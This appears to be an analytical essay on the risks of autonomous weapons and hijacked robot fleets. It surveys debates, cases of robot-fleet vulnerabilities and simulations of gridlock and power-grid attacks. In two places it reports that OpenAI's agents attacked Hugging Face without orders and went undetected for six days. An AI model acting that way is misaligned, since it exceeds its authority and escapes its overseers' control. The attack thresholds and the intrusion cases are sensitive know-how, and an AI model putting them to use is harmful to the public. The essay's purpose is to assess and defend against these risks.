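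Tollast warns against dismissing autonomous drone technology because it is not used at scale. A 2007 study predicted that one operator could never reliably control more than five vehicles, even if their autonomy were perfect, but one operator can now control 100. In 2025 Ukraine used 117 partly autonomous drones to attack Russian strategic bombers in Operation Spiderweb. However, Ukraine's security service spent about eighteen months preparing the raid, so the drones saved less human labour than one might expect from their number.

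Cost may also hold armies back. In RUSI's *Are drone swarms the future of aerial warfare?*, Jack Watling says drones able to pick out individuals and navigate a city would be complicated and very expensive. Tollast replies, in effect, that chips, cameras and sensors have become cheap enough for armies to use them up like ammunition. If prices keep falling, cost will only delay such weapons.

King's point about dependence on other weapons applies most strongly to an army that wants to take and hold ground, and much less to an attacker who only wants to kill civilians. His point about offence and defence is a useful correction, because drones can also hunt other drones, but it doesn't show which side will gain more.

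King chooses to study what armed forces have done over the past two decades rather than speculate about the distant future. He cites the philosopher David Hume, who argued that past regularities never guarantee future ones. Hume's argument is a good reason to distrust confident forecasts of robot war, but it applies equally to forecasts that war will stay much as it is. King accepts that his findings may become outdated.

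He worries most that technology companies now help run military operations and so influence how wars are fought. Jacobin's *Killer Robots and the Fetish of Automation* (2026), a review of the book, likewise calls fears of killer robots a distraction from the merger of Silicon Valley and the arms industry. This argument about priorities overlaps with Forethought's concern about coups, since a company that runs an army's software is well placed to influence whom the army obeys.

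Sceptics often suspect that someone profits from the alarm, and defence contractors do gain if governments believe that AI weapons will be decisive. But Weber (2023), in *Autonomous drone swarms and the contested imaginaries of artificial intelligence*, argues that armies and arms makers also play down the dangers by presenting these weapons as precise and clean. The industry has reason to exaggerate how well its weapons work and to understate the deaths they might cause, so its motives are a poor guide to the size of the risk.

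### Automation and stable institutions

*War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, comes closer to ruling out a robot catastrophe. It suggests that fully autonomous robot armies "may be simply impossible" because war destroys the conditions that make automation work.

The argument starts from an economic model in which a decision requires data, a prediction based on the data, a judgement about which outcome is best, and an action. Machine learning makes prediction easier, but someone still has to supply good data and decide what the organisation wants. Companies can do both because they have shared standards, enforceable contracts and fairly predictable customers. In war, enemies hide, lie and corrupt each other's data, while politicians and generals disagree about what they are fighting for. According to the article, AI will therefore probably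 help most with logistics, administration and other military tasks that resemble civilian work.

It draws on David Parnas, a computer scientist who resigned in the 1980s from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan to shoot down nuclear missiles. Parnas argued that nobody could make the software reliable, because engineers could not test it in a real nuclear war and the enemy could change its missiles on the day of the attack. Programmers usually make military software dependable by correcting it in the field, but this war would last only 30 to 90 minutes.

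An attack by a hundred thousand robots would face a similar problem, since the attackers could hardly rehearse it at full scale. But Parnas was judging a missile defence, which would let through enough warheads to destroy a country if it failed half the time, whereas a robot attack with the same failure rate could still kill a great many people.

The article also considers eight conditions that the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the computer scientist Tom Mitchell say make a task suitable for machine learning. The table gives five of them in shortened form, along with the article's assessment of war. The last column applies the same conditions to an indiscriminate attack on civilians, which the article does not assess.

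| Condition | War | Indiscriminate attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clear goals and feedback | Goals are disputed and keep changing | The goal is simple |
| No long reasoning or common sense needed | Command depends on both | Much less of either is needed |
| Errors are tolerable | Often, but not in nuclear operations or hostage rescues | The attacker may not care about errors |
| The task changes slowly | The enemy constantly adapts | Civilians adapt too, with fewer means |
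| No special dexterity or mobility needed | War is physically demanding | Walls, doors and distance remain obstacles |

The institutional argument is therefore much stronger against robot generals than against crude massacre, which fits Choussat's view that a massacre needs less autonomy than a battle. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) argue more generally in *Stop Saying "AI"* that a criticism of one military AI system may not apply to another. Unreliability is a flaw in both a strategic adviser and a weapon, but only the weapon's failures kill people directly.

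The argument is also weaker for hijacked civilian robots, because a hijacker would strike in peacetime, when maps are accurate, networks work and traffic follows familiar rules. The article says that ride-hailing still needed a human driver's judgement, yet Waymo now runs thousands of cars without drivers. That fits the theory, because city traffic is highly regulated, but it also means that the robots would be most capable when the attack began and less capable as it disrupted charging, communications and repairs. The institutional argument is therefore a better reason to doubt a long robot insurgency than to doubt a sudden attack.

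In 2026, OpenAI's agents organised their attack on Hugging Face without orders, which is hard to reconcile with the article's claim that AI automates only prediction. However, the agents worked entirely inside computer networks, where standard protocols and instant feedback create the kind of orderly setting that AI needs, according to the theory.

The article predicts that AI will be useful for conflict inside shared institutions, such as sabotage, espionage and especially repression. An authoritarian state has plenty of data about its citizens, and its leaders agree that they want to stay in power. The article warns that democracies with authoritarian tendencies could use AI in the same way. Its argument implies that a government turning machines on its own people is a greater concern than robot armies fighting each other.

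It also predicts that robots will make some wars longer. An enemy can judge how much a country is willing to suffer for its aims from the deaths of its soldiers, but not from the loss of its robots. An enemy who wants to test that willingness may attack civilians instead, or keep fighting for years. This harm is serious but much slower than the simultaneous attack that most of the other writers have in mind.

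### Slow adoption and scattered defences

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University, compares AI with earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity. They expect its economic effects to be large but slow to arrive, because companies have to build products, reorganise work and satisfy regulators. In slides on the essay, Narayanan says the transformation will take place "over decades". Narayanan and Kapoor present this as their median expectation, without giving probabilities.

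If Kapoor and Narayanan are right that adoption will be slow, countries will have more time to secure robots before depending on them. But slow adoption does not protect against an attacker who already has a capable system, as they acknowledge in a later essay, the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* An attacker does not have to retrain staff or wait for a regulator, so Kapoor and Narayanan's view of misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI.

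People who think the danger is overstated argue that defenders can keep up if governments invest in resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. The usual alternative is nonproliferation, or keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation has partly worked because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no comparable bottleneck, since the techniques are widely known and models that anyone can download are only months behind the best ones. To keep dangerous capabilities scarce, a government would have to license models, restrict downloads and tighten the rules with each advance, and one breakthrough that made training cheaper could still defeat these controls.

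Resilience means putting defences in many places. For example, experts could use AI to find weaknesses in the computers of schools, hospitals and power companies before attackers do. Laboratories that sell synthetic DNA could screen their orders better. Like the precautions that Dubber and Lazar recommend, these measures would be useful even if the worst attack never happened.

This case is persuasive for models, which are easy to copy. It is less persuasive for fleets of robots, because a fleet may have a single control point that its maker can protect. Securing one update server is usually easier than preparing every household for a hostile robot, so some of the best defences may well be the ones that makers build into their own systems.

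It is possible to reject nonproliferation and still accept that the danger is real. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner broadly accepts the worry that misuse of AI could kill thousands or millions of people, but considers strict controls on access both ineffective and harmful to freedom. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) treats adaptation as a complement to limits on what AI systems can do. Even a delay of a few months could be valuable if defenders used it to repair their systems.

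Critics also doubt that advanced AI will spread slowly once it exists. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes this claim, along with the claim that policymakers can give "speculative" risks low priority. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a forum post, argues that a gradual start does not show that later effects will be gradual.

AI's abilities in software have advanced extremely fast, as the hacking tests of 2025 and the attack on Hugging Face indicate, so anyone who expected slow technical progress there was wrong. Economic adoption has been slower. Kapoor and Narayanan cite the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them that growth is still about average and that American unemployment is below 5%. Factories are still testing humanoid robots. The case for slow diffusion is therefore more reassuring about robots, which someone has to build and sell, than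 about software agents, which an attacker can just run.

The other uncertainty is whether anyone will pay for resilience. If governments neglect it, the argument that it would work offers little reassurance. Narayanan's slides say that preparations for catastrophic risks are "on track", but the later essay calls governments' record on resilience underwhelming and blames a political system in which blocking action is easier than coordinating it.

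### Cyber catastrophes that did not happen

In 2012 the US defence secretary, Leon Panetta, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would cause physical destruction and loss of life, but no such attack has followed. Sceptics can reasonably ask why warnings about robots and software agents should prove more accurate.

Past cyberattacks have caused large losses, but the world has absorbed them. WannaCry and NotPetya caused $14 billion of damage, less than 0.02% of the world's 2017 economic output of about $80 trillion. When hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 Ukrainian customers in December 2015, engineers restored it within hours, partly by operating equipment by hand.

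Kapoor and Narayanan attribute part of this record to how defenders responded to earlier threats. When worms began to spread, companies improved browsers and operating systems, paid people to report flaws and learned to distribute fixes faster. Nobody restricted access to the internet. Tools that automatically search software for flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone can download them. They helped defenders more than attackers, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems. The change was still painful, and for a time a fifteen-year-old could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines.

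Some of the record is luck, however. In May 2017 the security researcher Marcus Hutchins stopped WannaCry from spreading by registering a web address he had found in its code, without knowing this would work. Restraint has probably mattered too, since the states most able to attack power grids have had good reasons not to start a war. Warnings may also have prompted some of the defences that later made them look exaggerated.

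A record without catastrophes is also weak evidence about the risk of rare events. Suppose the chance of a cyberattack that kills thousands of people is 1% a year, independent of other years. The chance of thirty years without one is then 74% (0.99³⁰), yet the chance of at least one in the next decade is almost 10%. Thirty years without such an attack is strong evidence only against an annual risk of roughly 10% or more, because a 10% annual risk would leave only about a 4% chance of going that long without one.

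The record therefore refutes predictions that a cyber catastrophe was imminent, but it can't show that one is impossible. It also comes from a period when skilled attackers were scarce, and AI agents may be ending that scarcity. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves think AI could upset the balance between attack and defence again, and they expect poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk.

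People can undo less of the damage from hijacked robots than from hacked office computers. A company can restore its files from a backup, and a software repair can protect computers the attack has not yet reached. If hijacked robots injured thousands of people in the first hour, the same repair would prevent further injuries but do nothing for those already hurt. Past cyberattacks are therefore a better guide to how quickly engineers could regain control of a fleet than to how many people would die before they did.

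## Can one actor take command of a whole fleet?

Since 2025 security researchers have found ways into several fleets of robots. Their findings are the best available test of two premises: that many machines share control points, and that a hostile actor could take those control points over. News stories often describe such findings as takeovers of thousands of robots, but "takeover" can refer to four very different levels of control:

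- **Seeing data.** An intruder reads what the machines send, such as camera images, floor plans or conversations.
- **Steering one machine nearby.** An intruder within radio range controls a robot's movements.
- **Steering many remotely.** An intruder sends commands to a large number of machines over the internet.
- **Making many carry out a skilled task.** Each machine works towards the intruder's goal and adapts to its own surroundings.

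Sending thousands of robots one command is much easier than giving them a skilled task, which depends on what their software can already do.

The table compares what people demonstrated with what they said was possible.

| Case | Machines within reach | Demonstrated | Said to be possible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jeep Cherokee, 2015 | 1.4 million vehicles recalled | Partial remote control of one car | Remote control of many |
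| Pudu service robots, 2025 | The maker's whole fleet, number not given | Access to the control software | Sending many robots on false deliveries |
| Unitree robots, 2025 | Over 37,000 shipped, share affected unknown | Full access to a robot nearby | Spread from robot to robot |
| DJI Romo vacuums, 2026 | Nearly 7,000 | Seeing data from thousands | Steering many remotely |
| Shark vacuums, 2026 | Up to about 674,000 | Steering one remotely | Steering many remotely |
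| Unitree G1 EDU, 2026 | Unknown | Control nearby, with spread tested on two robots | Spread to any G1 in range |
| Energize Lab toys, 2026 | About 68,000 | Seeing data from the fleet and altering one toy remotely | Altering the whole fleet |

### Seeing into thousands of homes

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, who leads AI strategy at a holiday-rental company, used an AI coding assistant to build an app for driving his new DJI Romo robot vacuum with a PlayStation controller. DJI's servers treated him as the owner of nearly 7,000 vacuums (Fortune, 2026). A journalist from The Verge watched him demonstrate his access and reported that his laptop catalogued 6,700 DJI devices in 24 countries within nine minutes (reposted by Digitpatrox as *The DJI Romo robovac had security so poor*). He could reach more than 10,000 devices, including portable power stations that use the same servers.

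The journalist gave Azdoufal the serial number of a colleague's vacuum. Working from another country, Azdoufal could see that it was cleaning the living room with 80% of its battery left, and he produced an accurate floor plan of the house. He said he could also steer the vacuums and had tested this with a friend, but DJI had blocked that kind of access before the demonstration. The Verge therefore confirmed that he could see data on a large scale, but not that he could steer a fleet.

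DJI says it discovered the flaw itself in late January and released patches on 8 and 10 February. The first patch did not reach all of its servers. DJI told The Verge that it had solved the problem, but the demonstration about half an hour later showed that it had not. By the next morning Azdoufal had lost all access. DJI later paid him $30,000 for one discovery without specifying which, according to Briefly's *DJI will pay $30K to the man who accidentally hacked 7,000 Romo*. DJI's *Security and Continuous Improvement* says that the company found no evidence of misuse. It also says that the Romo already holds three security certifications, but apparently none of them guaranteed that the servers would check who owned each robot.

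Azdoufal then examined the Eiliko, a pocket-sized talking companion made by the Chinese company Energize Lab. TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) reports that he could read 13 million conversations from what appeared to be every active Eiliko, along with more than 31,000 profiles of children. A Verge reporter bought one and talked to it for ten minutes, and within minutes Azdoufal had the full transcript. Cybernews' *Eilik AI robot exposes over 8 million private chats* gives a figure of 8.3 million conversations, so the total is uncertain. Either figure suggests that he could read most of what owners had said to their toys.

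Azdoufal could also change how the Eiliko behaved. The toy's language model runs on the company's servers, so whoever controls those servers decides what the toy says. After Azdoufal altered a reporter's toy, it claimed that the reporter's parents had died in a car accident, and in a later test it gave sexually explicit commands. It still warned against getting into a stranger's car. Azdoufal said that an attacker could change every Eiliko at once. This is plausible because they all rely on the same servers, but he demonstrated such changes on only a few devices.

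Energize Lab did not respond. The Verge wrote to ten of its email addresses over more than a month, according to *Исследователь взломал систему роботов Eiliko, получив доступ к 13 млн разговоров* (2026), and Azdoufal had been trying to reach the company for longer. By mid-October 2026 the company had announced no fix. Cybernews reports that other hackers had already broken into one of Energize Lab's servers.

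### Steering machines from far away

In the best-known remote takeover of a vehicle, in July 2015, the security researchers Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek cut the power to the wheels of a Jeep Cherokee from miles away while a Wired journalist was driving it on a highway near St Louis. They could also disable the brakes at low speed, but could turn the steering wheel only when the car was in reverse. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles about nine months after the researchers began sharing their findings with the company. The phone company Sprint, whose network carried the attack, blocked it, and owners received a software fix on a USB stick.

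The largest fleet of robots in these cases belongs to SharkNinja, a Massachusetts company. A researcher who calls himself tokay0 bought two Shark vacuums and used one to control the other remotely. On models with a camera, he could control that too. *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026) reports that tokay0 saw more than 1.5 million serial numbers in one day, and that about 674,000 devices responded to a test message. Those devices were probably open to the same commands, which would make the exposed fleet almost a hundred times as large as DJI's. But *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (Modern Robotics & A.I., 2026) notes that tokay0 did not hack those devices. SharkNinja fixed the flaw on 20 July 2026.

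In 2024, according to The Verge, malicious hackers also took over other people's Ecovacs robot vacuums and used them to chase pets and shout racist slurs. This is good evidence that some people will hijack household robots if they can. We can learn little from it about fleets, because The Verge does not report how many vacuums the hackers controlled, and they could frighten a family with just one.

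Taking over drones could be more serious. In *Chinese Drone Giant DJI Fixed This Major Security Vulnerability*, Vanian (2018) reports that the security firm Check Point found a flaw that could have let hackers steal data and take control of fleets of DJI drones. Check Point told DJI in March 2018 and announced the discovery in November, after DJI had fixed it.

### Humanoids that could infect one another

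The Unitree cases differ from the others because the attacker had to start near a robot. In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published details of a flaw that gave anyone within Bluetooth range full access to several of Unitree's four-legged and humanoid models. According to PC Gamer, Makris called it the first public exploit of humanoid robots, and the pair said an infected robot could infect the next one in range. On 29 September IEEE's robotics society (RAS) updated its *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025) with a statement from Unitree, which said it had completed most of the fixes.

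A year later Olivier Laflamme found another way into the G1 EDU, a Unitree humanoid sold for research and education. He gained control of the computer that runs its movement, and used two robots in one room to test whether the attack could spread. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reports that in July, before Laflamme published, Unitree closed a gap in its cloud service, which stopped the attack as he had demonstrated it. The robot software Unitree released on 1 September reportedly blocks it too, but Laflamme has not checked this.

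Recorded Future's *Hacking Embodied AI* describes the 2025 flaw as a way to compromise a whole fleet. That description seems too strong. Like a disease, an attack that spreads by radio keeps growing only if each infected robot passes it to more than one other, on average. Two humanoids in different universities may never come within range. The attack could spread quickly through a warehouse, a trade fair or a rental depot, but would then probably die out unless someone moved the robots. Activant Capital, an investment firm, says that Unitree has reportedly shipped more than 37,000 robots, which is a very generous upper limit on how many an attacker could reach.

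A shared server is much more dangerous in this respect, because someone who controls it can reach robots in every country at once.

### Giving many machines a task

The closest anyone has come to making many hacked robots carry out a skilled task is the case of Pudu Robotics, a Chinese company whose robots carry food in restaurants. *I Hacked BellaBot and Every Robot from China's Biggest Robotics Company* (BobDaHacker, 2025) describes serious flaws in all of Pudu's products, including its cleaning and disinfection robots and a delivery robot with arms. Red Hot Cyber reports that an intruder could change orders, send robots to new places or disable every robot in a restaurant. Pudu ignored the researcher's emails and fixed the flaws only after he contacted its largest customers.

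A robot waiter can already get around tables and people on its own, so a hijacker would only need to change its destination. Many robots could head to new destinations at the same time, each in its own restaurant, without the hijacker having any AI of his own. This is an important exception to the argument that a hijacker would have to supply the intelligence to run a fleet.

But an attacker can only give a robot tasks that its maker designed it to do. Someone who hijacks a robot waiter can send it to the wrong table, but changing its destination won't enable it to break down a door. Driverless cars are more worrying because they are designed to drive to a chosen place. None of these cases involves a robotaxi company, so they don't show whether an outsider could give false destinations to a robotaxi fleet.

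Md Nur's *How one breached AI robot can disrupt an entire fleet* describes a planned test in 2024 in which a small robot called Erbai appeared to persuade twelve larger ones to leave a showroom in Shanghai. The video of the test is famous, but it is not evidence that anyone could do this without the owner's consent.

### How far the cases can be trusted

The lack of a public demonstration is weak evidence that commanding a whole fleet is impossible, because researchers can't lawfully move thousands of strangers' robots. Tokay0 experimented on vacuums he had bought, and Laflamme on two robots in one room. But a command that works on two machines might fail on a hundred thousand, for example because the maker's servers limit the traffic or because someone notices.

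The cases also come from a biased sample, since researchers who find nothing rarely make the news. On 2 December 2026 a group called the Robotic Hacking Community released a database of publicly known flaws. According to Modern Robotics & A.I., an attacker could exploit 167 of the 255 robot flaws listed over a network, without logging in or any action from the user. The database counts flaws rather than robots, so this does not mean that two-thirds of robots are open to attack. The group could confirm fixes for only 127 of the robot flaws, about half, compared with 90% of those in AI software. This suggests that robot makers are slower to repair their products or worse at announcing repairs.

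Even so, similar mistakes at several unrelated companies are unlikely to be a coincidence. IOActive (2026) researchers started with a single robot lawnmower and reached the maker's central server, where they counted 267 connections. At DJI, SharkNinja and Unitree, the servers verified a user's identity but did not properly check which robots that user owned. Makers can correct this elementary error cheaply, but it also means that finding a way in did not always take exceptional skill; Azdoufal, for example, says he isn't a security professional.

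The premise about control points therefore has strong support for connected household robots. The premise about hostile command has weaker support, because the public evidence falls well short of showing a hostile actor directing a whole fleet. Hostile command is quite plausible, though, if an outsider wants only to stop many machines or give them one simple command.

### The same channel for attack and repair

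Most of the makers repaired these flaws through the same kind of connection that had exposed their robots. SharkNinja changed its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything, and DJI's fix was also automatic. Unitree's new check protected even robots whose owners had never heard of the problem. A fleet without any control point would be harder to seize but much harder to repair. Jeep owners had to use the USB stick or visit a dealer, and some presumably did neither.

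Much depends on who controls the channel during an attack. The maker has large advantages because it owns or rents the servers, can switch them off, and can ask a cloud company or phone network to block the intruder. Sprint did this kind of blocking in 2015. An intruder who acts first may be able to remove some of these advantages. Spain's national cybersecurity agency has warned that flaws in the Vision 60, a robot dog used by armed forces, could let someone on its local network cut off the real operator and keep them from regaining control. The agency knew of no fix. This affects one robot at a time, but an intruder who could lock a maker out of its own servers would be far harder to stop.

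Switching off the servers would silence an Eiliko, but it might not stop a robot with enough onboard computing. Makers could design robots to stop safely when they lose contact, but then anyone able to block the connection could stop the whole fleet. That might cause an emergency if hospitals or ports relied on the robots.

An attacker can act faster than a manufacturer can respond. Azdoufal needed nine minutes to catalogue 6,700 devices, while DJI took roughly two weeks to repair a flaw that it says it already knew about. This comparison is a little unfair to DJI, because a company that saw its robots injuring people would probably shut down its servers before writing a patch. But it would have to notice the attack and have someone available to respond. OpenAI took six days to detect that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and Energize Lab did not answer its email.

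Makers can reduce the danger without giving up their remote channel to the fleet. They can require two employees to approve any command to the whole fleet, or send updates to a few hundred robots first and wait for signs of trouble. An intruder in control of the server might skip these steps, so the robots themselves would have to reject any update that lacked the second approval. These safeguards would also delay urgent repairs. That is acceptable for most household robots, since a vacuum can wait a day for its update, but makers need an exception for commands that only stop the robots, so that they can halt an attack in progress.

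### Fleets controlled from abroad

RAND researchers worry that China could compel its robot makers, and similar reasoning lies behind US restrictions on foreign technology in cars and drones. In January 2025 the Commerce Department finalized a rule against Chinese and Russian technology in passenger cars. Its ban on software for automated driving and outside communication starts with model year 2027, and its ban on communication hardware starts with model year 2030. Gina Raimondo, then the commerce secretary, had asked people to imagine hundreds of thousands of Chinese cars on American roads that someone in Beijing could disable at once. Her example is more believable than a robot uprising because the attacker would only have to order the cars to stop.

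Carmakers asked for more time to replace their hardware suppliers, and China's government accused Washington of stretching the idea of national security. In December 2025 the Federal Communications Commission, which must approve radio equipment before anyone can sell it in the United States, barred new foreign-made drone models and important components. DJI sued in February 2026, arguing that the restrictions unfairly limited its American business. The US Army had told its members to stop using DJI drones as early as 2017, according to SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums*.

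Critics say the government has never shown that the danger is real. Techdirt argued in July 2026 that officials had offered "absolutely no hard evidence" and mainly wanted to protect less popular American manufacturers. DJI published the results of five months of testing in which the American security firm OnDefend found no critical, high or medium risks in two DJI drone systems.

That result is reassuring about outsiders, at least for those two systems. No test can settle the government's main worry, because DJI could pass and still send out a harmful update the next day if Beijing ordered it to. But the same reasoning applies to almost any connected product from a country that can coerce its companies, so a government that uses this argument should at least explain why drones are a more likely means of attack than phones or routers. None of the cases above involved a maker turning its own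 robots against their owners.

Storing the data in the United States would not solve the problem either. Finisterre told The Verge that an American server does not stop DJI's employees in China from gaining access, and Azdoufal had reached devices around the world from Barcelona.

Restrictions based on a maker's country would also have missed the largest exposed fleet, since SharkNinja is American. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act applies to connected products from any country. According to Malwarebytes' *Hobby coder accidentally creates vacuum robot army*, it will require makers to build in security by December 2027, with fines of up to €15 million. Such a law addresses the mistakes that researchers have found, but it would do little to restrain a maker acting on its government's orders. The American drone restrictions apply only to new models, so the DJI drones that Americans already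 own can keep flying, and their owners will still need security updates from DJI.

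## How much harm could hijacked machines do?

Nobody has yet hijacked a large fleet and used it to hurt people, so the best estimates of the damage come from computer models. Most of these models simulate cars or household appliances receiving a simple command, such as "stop" or "switch on", which is also the kind of command an outsider could most plausibly give to a whole fleet today. The modellers assume that the attacker is already in control, so they estimate how much harm an attack would do but not how likely it is.

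### Cars that all stop at once

Vivek, Yanni and colleagues (2019), in *Cyber-physical risks of hacked Internet-connected vehicles*, simulated many connected cars stopping in traffic at once. The simulated drivers kept a realistic distance from the car in front and changed lanes when that helped. The researchers disabled cars at random on a three-lane road, from none of them to all of them. Traffic stopped completely in about 85% of the runs and kept moving at a much lower rate in the rest.

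An ordinary jam builds up gradually behind an obstacle. In these runs the road closed immediately, because disabled cars happened to stand across every lane with too little space for another car to pass between them. Physicists call this percolation. Vivek and colleagues derived a formula for its probability:

P = 1 − [1 − (x(2 − x))ⁿ⁻¹]^((Lρ)ⁿ), where x = s/L

Here n is the number of lanes, L is the length of the road, and ρ is the number of disabled cars per kilometre in each lane. The distance s is 14 metres, the smallest gap between the centres of two cars in neighbouring lanes that lets a third car through. The term x(2 − x) is the chance that two such cars stand too close together, and (Lρ)ⁿ counts the ways to pick one disabled car from each lane. For a road one kilometre long, the formula gives these chances of a complete blockage:

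| Disabled cars per km per lane | Two lanes | Three lanes | Four lanes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 11% | 0.6% | 0.03% |
| 6 | 64% | 15% | 3% |
| 13 | 99% | 82% | 46% |

Six cars per kilometre is less than 5% of bumper-to-bumper traffic, so a hijacker could block many two-lane roads with a small share of the cars. The formula very closely matched the simulations, and it also matched when the researchers picked cars at random from real recordings of American traffic. The recordings are a good test of how cars are positioned on a road, but they can't show what drivers would do after the cars around them stopped.

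Vivek and colleagues then applied the formula to a street map of Manhattan, closing each street at random according to its probability of blockage. With fewer than about 10 disabled cars per kilometre per lane, people could still reach nearly every hospital and fire station from anywhere on the island. At about 13, the network broke into separate pieces, and above 20, almost every street was blocked. Reaching 13 would require disabling about 10% of the cars that Manhattan's streets can hold, or 30% of the cars present in medium traffic.

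The four largest carmakers each account for about 10% of the vehicles registered in New York State. Vivek and colleagues estimate that hijacking one maker's cars at rush hour would have more than a 40% chance of breaking up the road network, and that hijacking two makers' cars would have more than a 95% chance.

These percentages probably overstated the danger in 2019, because they count all of a maker's cars as reachable. *Quantifying Urban Road Network Vulnerability and Resilience to Attacks* (2020) estimates that only 20% of American vehicles could connect to the internet then. If that share applied to each maker, one company's connected cars would have made up about 2% of traffic, far too few to divide the city. The percentages become more realistic as connected cars replace older ones.

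A robotaxi company's hijacked fleet would be a much smaller threat by this measure. Manhattan kept more than 95% of its street connections with up to about 2,500 cars disabled. Waymo's entire fleet is about 4,000 cars, spread over several cities. Local damage could still be serious. In one run, 2,500 disabled cars blocked more than 70% of the roads in the neighbourhood just south of Central Park.

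An earlier paper, *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (Vivek, Yanni and colleagues, 2017), models both the benefits of self-driving cars and the danger of hijacking. A road with only self-driving cars could carry nearly 20% more traffic at its peak than one with only human drivers. When half of the cars were self-driving and a hijacker disabled them all, peak flow fell by nearly 60%. Disabling just 10 to 20% of the cars on the road was enough to reduce flow substantially, but replacing that share of human drivers brought little benefit. A city could therefore become vulnerable well before its traffic improved much.

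Neither model estimates how many people would be hurt. Gridlock kills mainly by delaying ambulances and fire engines, and the number of deaths would depend on how long the streets stayed blocked. The Manhattan study covers only the immediate aftermath. Drivers could push some cars aside within minutes, but tow trucks would have to use the same blocked streets. The study acknowledges that no real event can test its predictions, because New York has had at most about 30 traffic accidents at once, far below the critical density.

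Cars that crashed would hurt more people directly than cars that stopped. But designers face a tradeoff, because a car that stops when it detects an intruder is less likely to hit anyone but more likely to block the road. Cars that could pull over before stopping would avoid much of this problem.

### Appliances and the power grid

Hijacked machines could also do damage without moving, by changing how much electricity they use. A grid has to match supply and demand from second to second. If demand suddenly exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency of the current falls below its normal 50 or 60 cycles per second. If it falls too far, safety equipment disconnects the generators to protect them, which makes the shortage worse. Extra demand can also overload power lines. When one line fails, its current moves to others, which may then fail too.

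*BlackIoT* (Soltan, Mittal and Poor, 2018) modelled an attacker who switches on a very large number of internet-connected air conditioners, heaters and similar appliances. It estimated that smart thermostats in North America could control 35 gigawatts of air conditioning, equal to 7% of peak winter demand in the United States. That figure covers every brand, so an attacker with one maker's control point would control only part of it.

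A year later, *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy* (Huang, Cardenas and Baldick, 2019) repeated the exercise on a model of a real North American grid with more than 5,000 connection points. The table compares the results for a sudden rise in demand.

| Rise in demand | Soltan and colleagues | Huang and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | Polish grid of 2008: 263 lines fail and 86% of demand loses power. Polish grid of 2004: one line fails, no outage | No outage |
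| 10% | Polish grid of 2004: 11 lines fail and 46% of demand loses power | Automatic cuts to 5% of demand, no cascade |
| 30% | Small test grid: every generator disconnects | Automatic cuts of up to 25%, and the grid splits into islands, but no general blackout |

Raising demand by the same percentage also takes far more appliances on a larger grid. A 1% rise took about 210,000 air conditioners in the Polish model and about 822,000 in the North American one, where a 30% rise would take about 24 million.

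### Why the two studies disagree

Much of the difference comes from load shedding, an automatic system that cuts off some customers when the frequency falls too low. It spares hospitals and other critical users, and it restores the balance between supply and demand before the generators disconnect. Soltan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not fully model such protections and that their cascades may therefore be a worst case.

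Huang and colleagues tested the effect of load shedding on the small grid that the earlier study had used. They simulated a 15% rise in demand twice. Without load shedding, all the generators disconnected and the whole grid lost power. With it, the grid cut off 15% of demand, but every generator and line kept working. This is strong evidence that load shedding explains much of the disagreement, because the grid and the attack were the same in both runs.

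The studies also treat overloaded lines differently. In the 2018 model, a line fails as soon as it carries more than its rated capacity. A real line heats up and sags under a moderate overload, but it can often keep carrying power for some time. Huang and colleagues calculated how long each line's safety equipment would take to disconnect it, and that delay gave the rest of the grid time to recover.

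The grids also differed. Operators normally follow the N-1 rule, which requires a grid to keep working after it loses any one component, such as a large power station. Texas, for example, keeps at least 2,700 megawatts in reserve, while 1% of its peak demand is only 700 megawatts. Huang and colleagues suspect that the 2008 Polish model did not meet this rule. The 2018 results are consistent with this, because the same 1% rise caused no outage on the 2004 version of the grid.

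The later study is therefore the better guide to a well-run grid. But it assumes that all the protections work as intended, and Huang and colleagues note that some past blackouts began when a wrongly configured safety device failed to act. A grid that has split into islands is also more vulnerable to the next fault. Restarting the system after a general blackout could take days.

### What later grid studies add

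*MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022) qualifies the reassuring 2019 paper, which Álvaro Cardenas also co-wrote. It argues that an attacker who knows the grid and its current condition could do more damage than one without that knowledge. This would favour states over lone hackers, since the attacker would need to understand power systems as well as have access to appliances.

*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) uses an open model from Britain's grid operator, with a total demand of about 40 gigawatts. In the model, automatic power cuts began when demand suddenly rose by 1,027 megawatts, or about 2.6%. Adding 500 megawatts of fast-acting batteries raised that threshold to 1,541 megawatts, and adding 400 or 600 megawatts also raised it by roughly the size of the batteries.

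The British threshold fits the results of Huang and colleagues, who found no power cuts at 1% and some at 10%. Reaching it would take about a million air conditioners drawing one kilowatt each. Robot vacuums could hardly reach it. All 674,000 Shark vacuums that answered a researcher's test message would add only about 20 megawatts if each used 30 watts while charging. A company that controls car chargers poses a much greater risk to the grid than one that makes small robots.

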